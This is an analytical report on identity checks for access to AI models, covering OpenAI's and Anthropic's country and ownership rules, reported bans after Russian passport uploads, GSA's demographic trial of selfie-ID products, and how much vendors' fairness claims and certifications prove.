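In the United States, software errors could exclude more people than a lack of ID does. System 6, the only one to meet both thresholds, rejected about 3% of genuine cards, while 1% of adult citizens have no ID. Retries would reduce the 3% figure, and system 6's result might not carry over to other states' IDs. People who want to use an advanced AI model are also probably more likely than average to have a current ID. In a country where a large share of adults lack any photo ID, that lack could exclude more people than software errors do.

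### Countries that are not on the list

OpenAI requires an ID from "one of our supported countries and territories". Its list of supported countries for the API omits Russia, China, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, Syria, Venezuela and North Korea, and includes Ukraine "with certain exceptions". It also includes Afghanistan, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, so OpenAI has not left out every country where documents are hard to check. The API list and the separate list for ChatGPT, *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, both concern where someone uses the service. If OpenAI applies the API list to documents too, it also restricts people by where their ID was issued.

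A Venezuelan software developer who has settled in Colombia can use OpenAI's API, because OpenAI supports Colombia. Under that reading of the rule, her Venezuelan passport would not count, even if it were genuine and the software read it correctly. A Colombian residence permit probably would count. Her access would then depend on whether she has got through the Colombian immigration system, which has nothing to do with whether she is likely to misuse a model.

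Applicants have struggled to find out whose documents are refused. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asked whether a Russian ID makes someone ineligible wherever they live, and nobody from OpenAI replied there. Another user pointed out that Persona's database has a category for Russia's internal passport, which suggests that the software can process one, but not that OpenAI will accept it.

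Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* leaves out Afghanistan, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which are all on OpenAI's API list. Anthropic says its identity check accepts IDs from "most countries" but does not name the exceptions.

### Anthropic's rules on ownership and location

Anthropic's regional rules go beyond a list of countries, but they do not mention citizenship. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), from an independent Russian news outlet, sets out whom they exclude:

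- people who are physically in an unsupported country, such as Russia or China
- companies registered in an unsupported country, and their employees, even those who work elsewhere
- companies in which people or organisations from unsupported countries hold a controlling stake

Meduza compared the May and November versions of the regional page and found no change, although several outlets presented these rules as new when Anthropic's revised usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026.

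The ownership rule dates from September 2025, when Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred organisations, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. It also feared that the companies would use Claude's output to train competing models. Both arguments concern an employer's obligations, so they give no reason to exclude a Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand and works for a local firm.

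A passport is a weak way to enforce these rules because it shows citizenship, but not where its holder lives or who employs them. Russian citizens in Moscow and Auckland can have the same kind of passport, and a German passport doesn't show that its holder works for a Russian bank.

### Bans after a Russian passport

Russian users began reporting blocked accounts on 1 October 2026, before the complaints about passports. According to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026), they included Roman Maresov, head of e-commerce at the Russian technology company Yandex, and a subscriber who had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Anthropic's letters cited suspicious signals that pointed to a breach of its rules. Anyone using Claude inside Russia was breaking Anthropic's regional rule, whatever ID they had.

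The later complaints are harder to explain that way. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported on 29 October that users had lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport to Persona. One was the subscriber in New Zealand, who had a four-year visa there and had paid for Claude two days earlier. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia, where Claude is also available. One user appealed but did not get the account back.

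A user in Georgia published an apparent letter from Anthropic, which said that automated systems had found many signals of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. Tech Times UK noted that nobody had independently authenticated the letter. If the letter is authentic, Anthropic was relying on more than the passport, though the passport could have been one of the signals.

Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its report. *Цифровое досье вместо паспорта. Как Claude может вычислять россиян* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, reports that by 4 December Anthropic had still not announced a ban based on Russian citizenship alone. Anthropic has confirmed its rules about location and ownership, but has neither confirmed nor denied that a Russian passport counts against an account.

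Reports from Chinese users suggest that nationality alone does not determine whether they are refused. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) collected mixed reports. Some people kept using Claude after showing a Chinese passport. One user passed on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November. These reports are also unverified, but they are inconsistent with a fixed rule against Chinese passports.

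Another explanation is that the identity check coincided with evidence about the user's location. Many Russians reach Claude through a VPN, which hides their real internet address. Yekaterina Okuneva of MWS AI, a Russian company with its own AI products, suggested to the Russian press that a dropped VPN connection could reveal the address and that Anthropic could keep it. Rouble amounts or Russian tax numbers in a user's files might also point to Russia, though Antipov found no public confirmation that Anthropic uses conversations in this way. Someone who moved from Russia to Georgia could still have such traces years later.

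The only published pass rate for an AI company's identity check also comes from MWS AI. Ivan Kopylov, a technical lead there, estimated that fewer than 5% of the users in Russia whom Anthropic asked to verify had succeeded, and that about 90% of active Russian accounts had faced some restriction by the end of November. He based the estimate on industry contacts, social media posts and surveys of paying users, and left out Russians abroad.

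That number is not a false rejection rate, because almost everyone it covers was in Russia, where Anthropic does not allow the use of Claude and a refusal enforces the rule. The estimate omits Russians abroad, the people Anthropic might have refused by mistake.

In an invented example, Anthropic checks 1,000 people with Russian passports, of whom 900 are in Russia and 100 live in supported countries, and bans them all. The system looks 90% accurate because 900 of the bans are right, but it has wrongly refused everyone who was entitled to access. If most of the Russians abroad had moved their accounts properly and only 10 of the 100 had lost access, overall accuracy would be 99%. To tell these situations apart, outsiders would need to know how many people with Russian passports Anthropic checked in supported countries and how many of them it banned. By 12 November, EconoTimes reported, Anthropic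 had not published even the total number of identity checks or account closures.

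## What happens when ordinary people take the whole check on their own phones?

Many of them fail. The US General Services Administration had 3,991 people try five commercial identity checks on their own phones. The best product rejected 10.5% of them and the worst 53.1%, although the organisers had good reason to think they were all genuine. One product rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than other people, by more than the trial's allowance for chance.

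People applying for access to an AI model go through much the same process, so this trial is a better guide to their chances of passing than a test of any single step. But nobody in the trial was applying for AI access, and the vendors GSA named do not include Persona, which runs checks for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### GSA's 2022 finding about African American users

More than 100 million users sign in to government websites through Login.gov, which GSA runs. In 2022, GSA published a plan for making its services fairer. According to the plan, widely used face systems often wrongly reject a disproportionate share of African Americans and other people of color. FedScoop's *GSA tests find facial matching tech has ‘disproportionately high’ false rejection rates* reports that GSA had also tested major commercial face-matching products and found similar problems.

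FedScoop gives no error rates, product names or number of testers, so the finding indicates the direction of the gap but not its size. GSA blamed biased and incomplete training data, which may be right, but an underexposed selfie can cause the same rejection.

GSA promised in its *Equity Action Plan Summary* (2022) not to deploy face recognition or liveness detection until a rigorous review had given it confidence that the technology would not do disproportionate harm to vulnerable people. Government Executive (2023) reported that the Labor Department's inspector general had also urged "extreme caution" about using the technology for unemployment insurance. The trial was GSA's attempt to measure the problem properly.

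### Who took part, and what they did

GSA recruited participants from August 2023 to April 2024 through community outreach, social media and survey panels. It wanted equal numbers from five groups: Asian American and Pacific Islander, American Indian, Black, Hispanic and white. According to GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*, the agency set a target of 4,000 so it could tell real differences from random errors.

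According to GSA's *Outreach and Marketing*, a draft of the page for participants, they had to be US residents aged 18 or over with an unexpired driving licence or state ID card, a Social Security number and a phone plan in their own name. Those who finished got a $25 gift card. GSA also turned away anyone who declined a required demographic question or whose group was already full (*PRA Required Material*, 2023).

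Participants photographed their ID and took a selfie for each of five products, which GSA's platform presented in random order. In a fixed order, the last product might have looked better because people had practised, or worse because they were tired. Random order spreads these effects evenly across the products but does not remove them. On average, a participant had already used two other products before reaching any given one, so Ana, who would be taking her first check, might do worse than the trial suggests.

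The software could ask for another picture if one was unclear, but participants never learned whether a product had accepted them. Each rate in the trial therefore describes a single finished attempt. In real use, a company may let an applicant who fails try again.

Participants reported their own race, gender and age. They could also pick the closest match to their skin from the Monk Skin Tone Scale, a chart of ten shades from light to dark. Fatima and colleagues grouped the shades into 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 10 for their analysis. Homeland Security measured skin with a colour meter, which is more precise. Random mistakes in choosing a shade would mix the groups and bring their measured rates closer together, so self-reporting is more likely to hide a skin-tone gap than to create one.

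The only outcome that Fatima and colleagues report is the false rejection rate of the whole check.

### What the five products did

GSA kept the vendors anonymous, and Fatima and colleagues gave the products animal names. The band in the table is the range a group's rate could fall in without Fatima and colleagues calling the product inequitable.

| Product | Genuine people rejected | Margin, in points | Band | Groups outside the band |
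|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | 6% to 15% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander, below |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black, above; skin shades 7 to 10, above |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

Fatima and colleagues report 63.1% as the upper end of Hedgehog's band, but their margin puts it at 61.3%, so they probably swapped two digits. The error would matter only for a group whose rate fell between the two figures.

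None of the products passed 90% of genuine people, and only 5% of the system combinations in Homeland Security's earlier demonstration did. Small errors at several steps could add up to Marmot's rate.

The paper's heatmap gives each of the five products a rate for 13 groups: five by race or ethnicity, two by gender, three by age and three by skin tone. Only three of the 65 rates fell outside their bands, and two of those were for Dingo.

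Dingo rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants and 15.8% of participants overall. If Black participants made up a fifth of the sample, as GSA intended, Dingo rejected less than about 14.4% of the others. At those rates, out of 10,000 genuine people in each group, it would turn away almost 700 more Black people at a minimum. The result for the darkest shades is not independent of this one, because many of the same people are probably in both groups.

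Wombat rejected fewer than 9.7% of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, and rejected other participants more than 1.6 times as often. Fatima and colleagues describe this as more favourable performance for the first group, but the gap also disadvantages everyone else.

### How the test separates a gap from chance

Even a fair product would reject slightly different shares of each group in any one trial, just as two fair coins flipped many times rarely give the same number of heads. Fatima and colleagues estimated how large these chance differences could be by bootstrapping, which uses the trial's own data to imitate repeating the trial.

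1. They calculated the product's overall false rejection rate and the rate for each group.
2. They drew a new sample of the same size at random from the participants, putting each person back after the draw. Some people appeared several times and others not at all. Everyone kept their own groups and results.
3. They calculated the group rates in the new sample and compared each with the same group's original rate. They kept only the largest difference.
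4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until they had 1,000 such differences.
5. They put the 1,000 differences in order and chose one near the top, larger than 97.5% of them, as the margin.
6. They added the margin to the overall rate and subtracted it, and used the resulting band for every group.

Dingo's margin of 5.5 points around 15.8% gave a range of 10.3% to 21.3%. Black participants and those with the darkest skin had rates above that range, so Fatima and colleagues called Dingo inequitable.

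Keeping only the largest difference guards against false alarms. With separate tests on 13 unrelated groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a perfectly fair product would have a 49% chance of failing at least one. The groups in the trial overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still far too high.

This protection makes the band wide. The smallest group has the most variable rate, so it largely determines the margin for the other groups. Using the 97.5% point widens the band a little further. The differences already count deviations in both directions, so the 95% point would have been enough for a 95% band.

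### What "equitable" means in this trial

A product counted as equitable if its gaps could be due to chance, which is a much weaker standard than equal treatment. Marmot, the best product, could have rejected 6% of one group and 15% of another and still passed.

For large groups, the test can even miss a gap that is almost certainly not due to chance. Suppose Marmot rejected 8.5% of 2,000 men and 12.5% of 2,000 women. Both rates are inside its band, yet if the true rates were equal, a difference that large would turn up less than once in 10,000 trials. The test uses the same margin for every group, and because that margin has to allow for much smaller groups, it is too wide for groups of this size.

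A product can also benefit from having less data. Badger's overall rate is close to Wombat's, but its margin is 7.9 points, compared with Wombat's 4.9. Fatima and colleagues removed some participants' results for some vendors, and Badger's margin suggests that its smallest group was less than half as large as Marmot's. If Badger's groups had been the size of Marmot's, its band would have ended at about 19.4% instead of 22.2%.

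A larger sample could have narrowed the band and changed the verdict. Fatima and colleagues note that Badger's rate for people with skin shades 7 to 10 was close to the upper limit. If "close" means within two or three points, a narrower band would have flagged it, though a larger sample could also have moved the measured rate. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* reported that Badger returned similar results across all demographic groups, which is more than the trial can support.

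Wombat and Hedgehog also had rates near their upper limits for the darkest group, which had only 576 people. With Dingo over its limit, four of the five products did badly for people with the darkest skin. Three of those results could each be due to chance. Together they look more like a pattern, although they are not independent because the same 576 people took all the checks.

The shared participants also suggest an explanation. The five products had different software, but each person used the same phone and ID for all of them, and probably the same room. If a dim room or a weak camera made a selfie hard to read, several products could fail on it. The published results cannot confirm this, because they do not show whether the same people failed repeatedly.

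Hedgehog had no flagged groups, yet it rejected more than half of all genuine people, so a lack of flags is little evidence of quality. Its band was wide enough that it could reject 45% of one group and 61% of another without either being flagged. The ratio between those rates is only 1.4, but the 16-point difference would mean 1,600 more rejections per 10,000 people, which is more than Marmot's rejections across all groups.

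### A test that could support equal treatment

To show that a gap is small, a tester has to choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and then check whether the data rule out a larger one. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) covers tests that can certify that a group's disparity is below that limit.

NIST's limit for identity services, that no group's error rate be more than 25% above the whole population's, could serve as the tolerance. For Marmot, this would allow a group rate of up to 13.1%. Suppose Marmot had rejected 10.5% of the 576 people with the darkest skin, the same as its overall rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, the group's true rate would probably be no higher than 12.6%, so Marmot would pass. If it had rejected 11.5%, the true rate could be as high as 13.7%, and nobody could certify the product even though the measured gap was only one point. This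 simplified calculation ignores the number of groups and the uncertainty in the overall rate.

Under this kind of test, a vendor with too little data fails, whereas in GSA's trial it is more likely to pass. The drawback is that the trial would need about three times as many participants, or nearly 12,000, to shrink Marmot's margin to the 2.6 points that NIST's limit allows. Even then, GSA's method would miss a true gap of exactly 2.6 points about half the time.

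### People missing from the results

The error rates include only people who completed all five checks. Others gave up midway for technical or personal reasons, and Fatima and colleagues do not say how many. They acknowledge that leaving these people out may make the rates look too low, since they may have been less comfortable with the technology.

Leaving out people who gave up could also hide a demographic gap. In an invented example, 800 people from each of two groups finish the check, and the product rejects 84 in each group, or 10.5%. Another 20 people from group A and 120 from group B give up. If the product would have rejected half of those who gave up, the rejection rates for everyone who started would be 11.5% for group A and 15.7% for group B, but the published rates would be equal because they count only people who finished.

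GSA's draft page told participants that the agency would delete the information of anyone who did not complete the study, so a later analysis probably can't recover these cases.

Some of the people most likely to have trouble with a check for AI access could not take part in the trial. GSA accepted only US licences and state ID cards, so the trial does not measure how the products handle passports, residence permits or foreign IDs. Participants needed a Social Security number, which excluded many recent immigrants, and a phone plan in their own name, which probably excluded people on a relative's account. GSA also recognised that people with disabilities might find the study inaccessible, because they had to photograph their ID and their face.

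The way the organisers decided who was genuine may also have distorted the results. GSA says the study platform verified participants with face matching as well as consumer records. If a failed face match made someone look suspicious, the analysts might have removed genuine people whose faces the software handled badly. The data would then be missing the most wrongful rejections from the groups with the most errors. Staff reviewed every transaction manually, which reduces the risk, but Fatima and colleagues do not explain why they removed some participants' results.

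### Was the best product also the most lenient?

The trial's published results don't show whether Marmot rejected the fewest genuine people because its software was better or because it also let more impostors through. GSA mixed known fraudulent attempts in with the real ones to keep vendors from tuning their software to accept everyone, but the published results leave them out. In Homeland Security's document test, the system that rejected the fewest genuine IDs accepted about 14% of the fakes, so such a trade-off can be large.

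A company that guards a powerful AI model might make its check stricter than the vendor's usual setting, which would raise the false rejection rate. GSA presumably still has the fraud results and could show how the products compare on both kinds of error.

Fatima and colleagues defend a false rejection rate above 10% by arguing that proving identity in person is less convenient, and that relying on a name, birth date and Social Security number is easier for criminals to defeat. This argument is reasonable for government benefits, where officials can send someone to an office, but weaker for an AI company that offers no other way to get access. Fatima and colleagues also suggest checking details against official records, such as those of a state's motor vehicle department, which might let through some genuine people whose licence photos the software could not judge.

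### Do these results apply to other vendors?

GSA chose the five products partly because they fitted the study's schedule and technical platform, so they are not a random sample of the market. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* reports that GSA's 2023 privacy assessment named six possible vendors: TransUnion, Socure, Jumio, LexisNexis, Incode and red violet. Nobody outside the project knows which vendor has which animal code name, so a company cannot use the study to pick a vendor.

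Jay Meier, an executive at the face recognition company FaceTec, criticised this selection in Biometric Update's *GSA biometrics evaluation raises scope and purpose questions ahead of pilot*. He argued that GSA was not a testing authority and that the companies it tested typically buy their face matching from someone else. FaceTec competes with such companies. Meier also claimed that 3D face systems have no bias, but the article includes no evidence for this.

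His point about outsourcing fits the facts, however. Incode was the only one of the six that had submitted its own algorithm to NIST's test of one-to-one matching, yet three of the five products used algorithms that NIST had tested. At least two vendors therefore probably got their algorithms from another company. An applicant may learn little from the name on the screen about whose software is comparing her photos.

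The products are also more than two years old. Vendors have had time to improve them, and a retest could give quite different rates.

### The missing analysis

Fatima and colleagues published their paper in September 2024, and GSA called the results preliminary. It promised a final, peer-reviewed report in 2025, with a statistical analysis of every step. GSA wanted to find out which step caused the most false rejections, whether any group did worse at a particular step, and whether people with newer or more expensive phones failed less often.

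GSA does not appear to have published that report or announced its cancellation. The web page that described the plans is now marked as archived. The trial grew out of the racial equity programme of the Biden administration, which left office in January 2025. The change of administration may explain the silence.

Without this analysis, nobody can tell whether Dingo needed a better matching algorithm, a better camera screen or better handling of worn licences, and each remedy would help different people. Homeland Security's 2025 rally cannot provide it, because the organisers examined the steps separately and supplied the phones.

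GSA started using face matching before the final report came out. In October 2024, weeks after the preliminary results were released, it announced that Login.gov could compare a user's selfie with their ID photo, according to Biometric Update's *US congressional investigator specifies Login.gov’s persistent technical issues*. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the vendor's algorithm was among the highest performers in NIST's testing. But in GSA's own trial, all three products that used NIST-tested algorithms rejected at least 10.5% of genuine users.

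## How much do vendors' fairness claims prove?

Most fairness claims from vendors prove only that, in one test of one step of an identity check, any gap between groups was small enough to be due to chance. None of the claims below includes a false rejection rate by group for the whole check. Persona matters most here because it runs checks for both OpenAI and Anthropic. It has published no false rejection rate for any named group at any step.

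### What is public about Persona

Anthropic says it chose Persona for its technology, privacy controls and security safeguards. Persona's case for its own fairness comes from one of its product managers, Lee (2022), who wrote in *How we're reducing AI bias at Persona* that NIST regularly audits the model behind Persona's face matching. The current version of the article, from January 2026, gives that model a "worst-case single-demographic" false match rate of 0.00086 and a false non-match rate of 0.0019.

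The first figure, about 1 in 1,160, is good if NIST measured it at its usual threshold, since the highest group rate on Grother's chart for the CloudWalk algorithm was about 1 in 150. But nobody outside Persona can check it, because Lee does not name the model, its version or the threshold. GSA also cites NIST's tests in support of Login.gov's face matching, and it has not named its supplier either, according to Biometric Update.

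The false non-match rate matters more to genuine applicants. Lee does not make clear whether the rate given is for the worst group or for everyone. NIST's test also uses airport photos rather than selfies and licence portraits. If the rate did carry over, the face match would turn away 19 genuine people in 10,000. The best product in GSA's trial turned away 1,050 in 10,000, so a large demographic gap could arise at steps that Lee's figure does not cover.

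Persona also runs its own audits on people with darker skin. Lee reports "virtually no material bias" at the start and improvement since then, but gives no numbers. Lee is more open about the causes of failure, which include worn holograms, glare, blurry ID portraits, and shadows that affect darker faces more. Lee advises customers to plan a fallback for rejected users, such as manual review. OpenAI, a Persona customer, lets nobody override the result of its organisation verification.

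Lee refers to "model developers" separately from Persona, which suggests that another company makes the face-matching model. Persona's published list of suppliers that handle its customers' data includes no face-matching or liveness company. It lists Amazon's cloud service for "Image Processing", a term too vague to show whether that includes face matching. A developer whose software runs on Persona's own servers might not have to be listed. Anthropic and OpenAI are listed as optional suppliers of "Data Extraction and Analysis", so their models may read the text on some IDs.

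The one public laboratory result for Persona concerns its liveness check. iBeta (2023), a testing laboratory, attacked the check 1,500 times on two phones with five types of fake face, and none got through. Software that rejected everybody would have had the same score. iBeta also measured how often the check rejected genuine people, but put that rate in a final report rather than in its public letter.

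iBeta described the product as an active check, the type that rejected older people more often in Homeland Security's tests. That is a reason to ask Persona for its error rates by age, but it is not evidence that Persona's software has the same fault. The AI companies may also use a newer version or a different product.

The FIDO Alliance's September 2026 list of five companies with face-verification certificates did not include Persona. Searches of the web, news and Persona's site found no error rates by demographic group for its liveness check, its document validation or the whole process.

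Some leaked files are relevant to the risk of false matches. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had found nearly 2,500 Persona files on the open internet, at an address authorised by the US government. The files showed that Persona compared faces with watchlists, so it has software for searching collections of faces. A false match in such a search can block a genuine person. The files do not show that OpenAI or Anthropic uses this software.

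### Four claims by other vendors

Other vendors have published more. ID R&D's *Mitigating Demographic Bias in Facial Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes a laboratory test of the company's liveness check. IDEMIA Public Security (2025) and Paravision announced good results in Homeland Security's tests. The British company iProov holds a face-verification certificate from the FIDO Alliance (2024).

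| Vendor | Who arranged the test | Step tested | People tested | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID R&D | The vendor, which hired the laboratory BixeLab | Liveness check | Not published | A summary and a confirmation letter |
| IDEMIA | Homeland Security | Liveness check | 661 for active systems | Results without vendors' names |
| Paravision | Homeland Security | Face match, including finding the ID portrait | 1,632 | Results under code names, and Paravision's own figures |
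| iProov | The vendor, which applied for the certificate | Liveness check and face match together | At least 25 | A certificate with overall rates |

BixeLab calculated one measure of bias each for race, gender and age, and called the software unbiased on all three because each measure was below its cut-off. The measure was 0.0025 for race (cut-off 0.0031), 0.002 for gender (cut-off 0.004) and 0.0008 for age (cut-off 0.002).

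The cut-offs that ID R&D calls "critical target values" are limits on what chance could explain, like the bands in GSA's trial, not a standard of fairness. They narrow as more people take part. With four times as many people, the cut-off for race would have been roughly half as high, about 0.0016. If the larger test had again found 0.0025, BixeLab would have had to call the software biased. But if the original 0.0025 was mostly due to chance, it would probably have shrunk too. Readers cannot judge which is more likely, because ID R&D has not published the number of people in each group.

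ID R&D itself argues that equal error rates are not enough. If a liveness check rejected 25% of every group, it would be unbiased in one sense, but one genuine user in four would fail. The company therefore requires the rates to be both equal and low. Its public table gives only the bias measures, so a buyer cannot use it to check whether the rates are low.

During development, ID R&D noticed that its software did worse on people wearing hijabs. The company collected more pictures and cut their rejection rate by 20%, but did not publish the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 5% to 4% or from 1% to 0.8%. BixeLab's test divided people only by age, gender and race, so a product could pass it and still reject women in hijabs more often than other women.

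BixeLab's full report is available only by request from ID R&D. BixeLab also tested New Zealand's identity check for the country's Department of Internal Affairs, which put the report online. The department was paying for a test of its own system, so it had much the same interest in a good result as ID R&D. But because its report is public, outsiders can see that only 148 people took part and work out how little a perfect score proves. The department also chose groups that suited New Zealand's population, comparing Māori with everyone else.

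IDEMIA claimed first place in Homeland Security's 2024 liveness test and "superior accuracy across demographic groups including gender, race, and skin tone". That list omits age, the trait with the clearest gap in the test. The omission may mean nothing, but IDEMIA didn't publish its error rates or code name, or say whether its system was active or passive. Low rejection rates were also common in the test, and the median passive system rejected nobody.

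Paravision disclosed its code name, MTDS 12, and its figures. In the 2025 test of matching selfies to IDs, its software wrongly matched 26 of nearly 8 million pairs of strangers, or about 1 in 300,000. The other systems that met all the department's standard goals made 60 to 146 such errors. Paravision's was also the only one of these systems to keep false matches below 1 in 10,000 when the impostor resembled the victim in age, sex and race.

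This last result is about fraud, even though it involves demographic groups. The rate combines look-alike pairs from every group, so software that confused pairs of elderly Black women far more often than pairs of young white men could still score well. Paravision did not publish false rejections by group either.

Paravision's software made few enough errors overall to limit the size of any gap in the test, at least for large groups. With its worst combination of phone and licence, it failed to process 1 of 298 licence images. If 60 of those images came from one group and none of the 60 failed, that group's true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, the most the department would accept from a system. Results from the other phones and licences would narrow that range if Paravision published them by group.

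### What a FIDO certificate requires

iProov's certificate gives a false rejection rate of 0.14% and no results by group. Che notes that it has no separate results for people with facial differences either. At the scheme's launch, the FIDO Alliance (2024) said that it assessed performance "across different demographics, including skin tone, age, and gender", and named iProov as the first to pass. Under the rules that applied to iProov, in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.0* (2024), the evaluation of demographic groups is optional. It remains optional in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025).

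| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Optional demographic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of people | 25 | 100 | 245 |
| Maximum false rejection rate, with a photographed ID | 7% overall | 7% overall | 6% in each group |

iProov has a Level 1 certificate. The FIDO Alliance mentioned at least 10,000 tests, but those are attempts rather than people, and as few as 25 participants can produce them. FIDO does require a mix of people even in the smallest tests. Each of three age bands and three ranges of skin tone must make up 25% to 40% of the participants, which is seven to ten people in a test of 25. One person whom the software always rejected would raise their group's rate by 10 to 14 percentage points, so a comparison of such small groups would be worthless.

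A vendor that chooses the optional evaluation must keep false rejections below 6% in each age, gender and skin-tone group. FIDO picked this limit because the groups may have only about 50 people, and it wanted less than a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist. But software with a real gap can pass, for example if it wrongly rejects 1% of men and 5% of women. With equal numbers of men and women, its overall rate would be 3%. NIST's rule for identity services allows a group's rate to be at most a quarter above the overall rate, or 3.75% in this case, so the same software would fail NIST's rule.

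The small groups can also hide a rate that is over the limit. If software truly rejects 10% of some group, and the laboratory tests 50 of its members once each, the measured rate will be below 6% about one time in nine.

FIDO's test is easier than a real application. Participants must have experience with the product, practise beforehand and be motivated to succeed. The vendor decides how many attempts a person gets before the software gives its final answer. If the software cannot extract the portrait from someone's ID, the laboratory replaces that person and leaves them out of the false rejection rate. The rate does count people whose selfie the software never captures, which makes it more complete than a false non-match rate.

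iProov was certified under the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2024), which one of its employees helped edit. Buyers should know this, although vendors often help write industry standards and an accredited laboratory, Ingenium Biometrics, did the testing.

By September 2026, the five certified companies had false rejection rates between 0% and 4.4%. FIDO's list gives no results by demographic group for any of them, so buyers cannot tell from it whether any company has taken the optional evaluation.

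### What the ISO standard adds

ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, is the international standard for measuring how a biometric system's performance varies between demographic groups. Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved* reports that it was edited by Yevgeniy Sirotin and John Howard of the Maryland facility that hosts Homeland Security's tests. The standard calls a difference in error rates between groups "differential performance". It covers categories, such as gender, and continuous traits, such as measured skin lightness.

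Testers can compare the groups' similarity scores, combine the differences into a single measure of equitability, or check each group against a fixed benchmark. The FIDO Alliance chose the benchmark method and set the 6% limit itself. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that a laboratory tested its product to the ISO standard even if the test found a wide gap between groups.

The choice of groups matters as much as the method, because a test that compared racial categories could miss the effect of skin tone that Vemury and Sirotin found among Black volunteers. A buyer who hears that a product "conforms" to the standard should ask which method and which groups the laboratory used.

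BixeLab tested ID R&D's software before the new standard existed and drew on older ISO standards for accuracy and liveness tests. Biometric Update reported that iBeta, which tested Persona's liveness check in 2023, gained accreditation for the new standard in 2025. Persona could now buy a test under that standard from iBeta.

### Why code names prevent checking

Vendors appear only by code name in the published results of Homeland Security's 2025 selfie-matching test. If two vendors have not disclosed theirs, an AI company choosing between them cannot tell whether either one met every goal or was among the three that rejected more than half of genuine people.

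Vendors can reveal their own results, but mostly the successful ones have a reason to. IDEMIA, Paravision, Incode and Microblink all announced good results. A buyer who relies on announcements therefore sees a sample that makes the market look better than it is. Lee cites Homeland Security's evaluations as evidence that the industry has improved, but does not say whether Persona entered one.

Buyers also can't identify a demographic gap from a vendor's code name alone. They can use Paravision's to look up its overall error rates, but not its rejection rates by group. Customers of the few passive liveness systems that had a significant gap in the earlier test may never learn about it.

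Neither IDEMIA nor Paravision explains why the department uses code names. The most likely reason is to encourage vendors to take part. Vendors participate under cooperative research agreements, and those with weak products might stay away if the department published failures under their names, so it would learn less about the whole market. Government agencies also avoid appearing to recommend products, and both companies' announcements include a notice that the results are not an endorsement.

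NIST's experience weakens the argument that naming vendors would discourage them from taking part in tests. It publishes developers' names beside their algorithms' error rates, including the bad ones, and 99 developers still took part in its 2019 study. The comparison is imperfect because submitting an algorithm is less work than entering a product in a test with volunteers. But a tester could also compromise by having vendors agree in advance to let any prospective customer see their named results, including those for each demographic group.

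## How large could the gap be for people seeking access to AI models?

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how large the gap is, because none of them has published pass rates by demographic group. The illustrative estimate below uses assumed numbers. It starts with a check that wrongly rejects one group twice as often as another, then accounts for retries, drop-out and other routes to access. In this example, between 0.8% and 20% of genuine applicants in the group rejected more often end up without access, depending on what happens after the first rejection.

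### What retries do to the gap

Suppose that the check wrongly rejects 10% of group A and 20% of group B at the first attempt, and that everyone gets three attempts and uses them all. The 10% is close to the rate of the best product in GSA's trial, but the doubling is a guess. Dingo, the only product in that trial whose rejection rate for Black participants was above its band, rejected them at least about one and a half times as often as other people.

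| Over three attempts | Group A without access | Group B without access | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt is a fresh chance | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.7 points | 8 |
| Half of those who fail first would fail every time | 5.0% | 10.1% | 5.1 points | 2 |
| Everyone who fails first fails every time | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 |

If the three attempts are independent, 0.1% of group A (0.1³) and 0.8% of group B (0.2³) fail all of them. Retries then raise the ratio of the two groups' rejection rates from 2 to 8, but cut the extra rejections in group B from 1,000 to 70 per 10,000 people. Failures caused by glare or a shaky hand might follow this pattern. In the bottom row, retries change nothing, as might happen when the software can't read a licence design.

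The middle row combines the two. Let *r* be the share rejected at the first attempt and *p* the share who would fail every time. Everyone else fails each attempt with probability *q* = (*r* − *p*) / (1 − *p*), so after *n* attempts the share without access is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*ⁿ. For group B, *r* is 20% and *p* is 10%, so *q* is about 11%. The share without access is 11.1% after two attempts and 10.1% after three, and more attempts would never bring it below 10%.

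Which row is most realistic depends partly on the company. OpenAI allows another attempt only where the notice or product offers one, so the first result is final for some of its applicants. Anthropic allows several attempts and says that retaking the photo or using another ID resolves most failures. If "most" means more than half, and this is true of both groups, Anthropic's users would do better than the middle row.

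Retries could leave a gap between two groups even if the check rejects both at the same rate at first. Suppose that it initially rejects 10% of each group, but 20% of group A's failures and 60% of group B's would recur on every attempt. After three attempts, 2.1% of group A and 6.0% of group B would have no access. If the groups were the same size, retries would still have fixed 60% of all failures, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement. A trial like GSA's, which recorded one attempt per product, would have found no gap.

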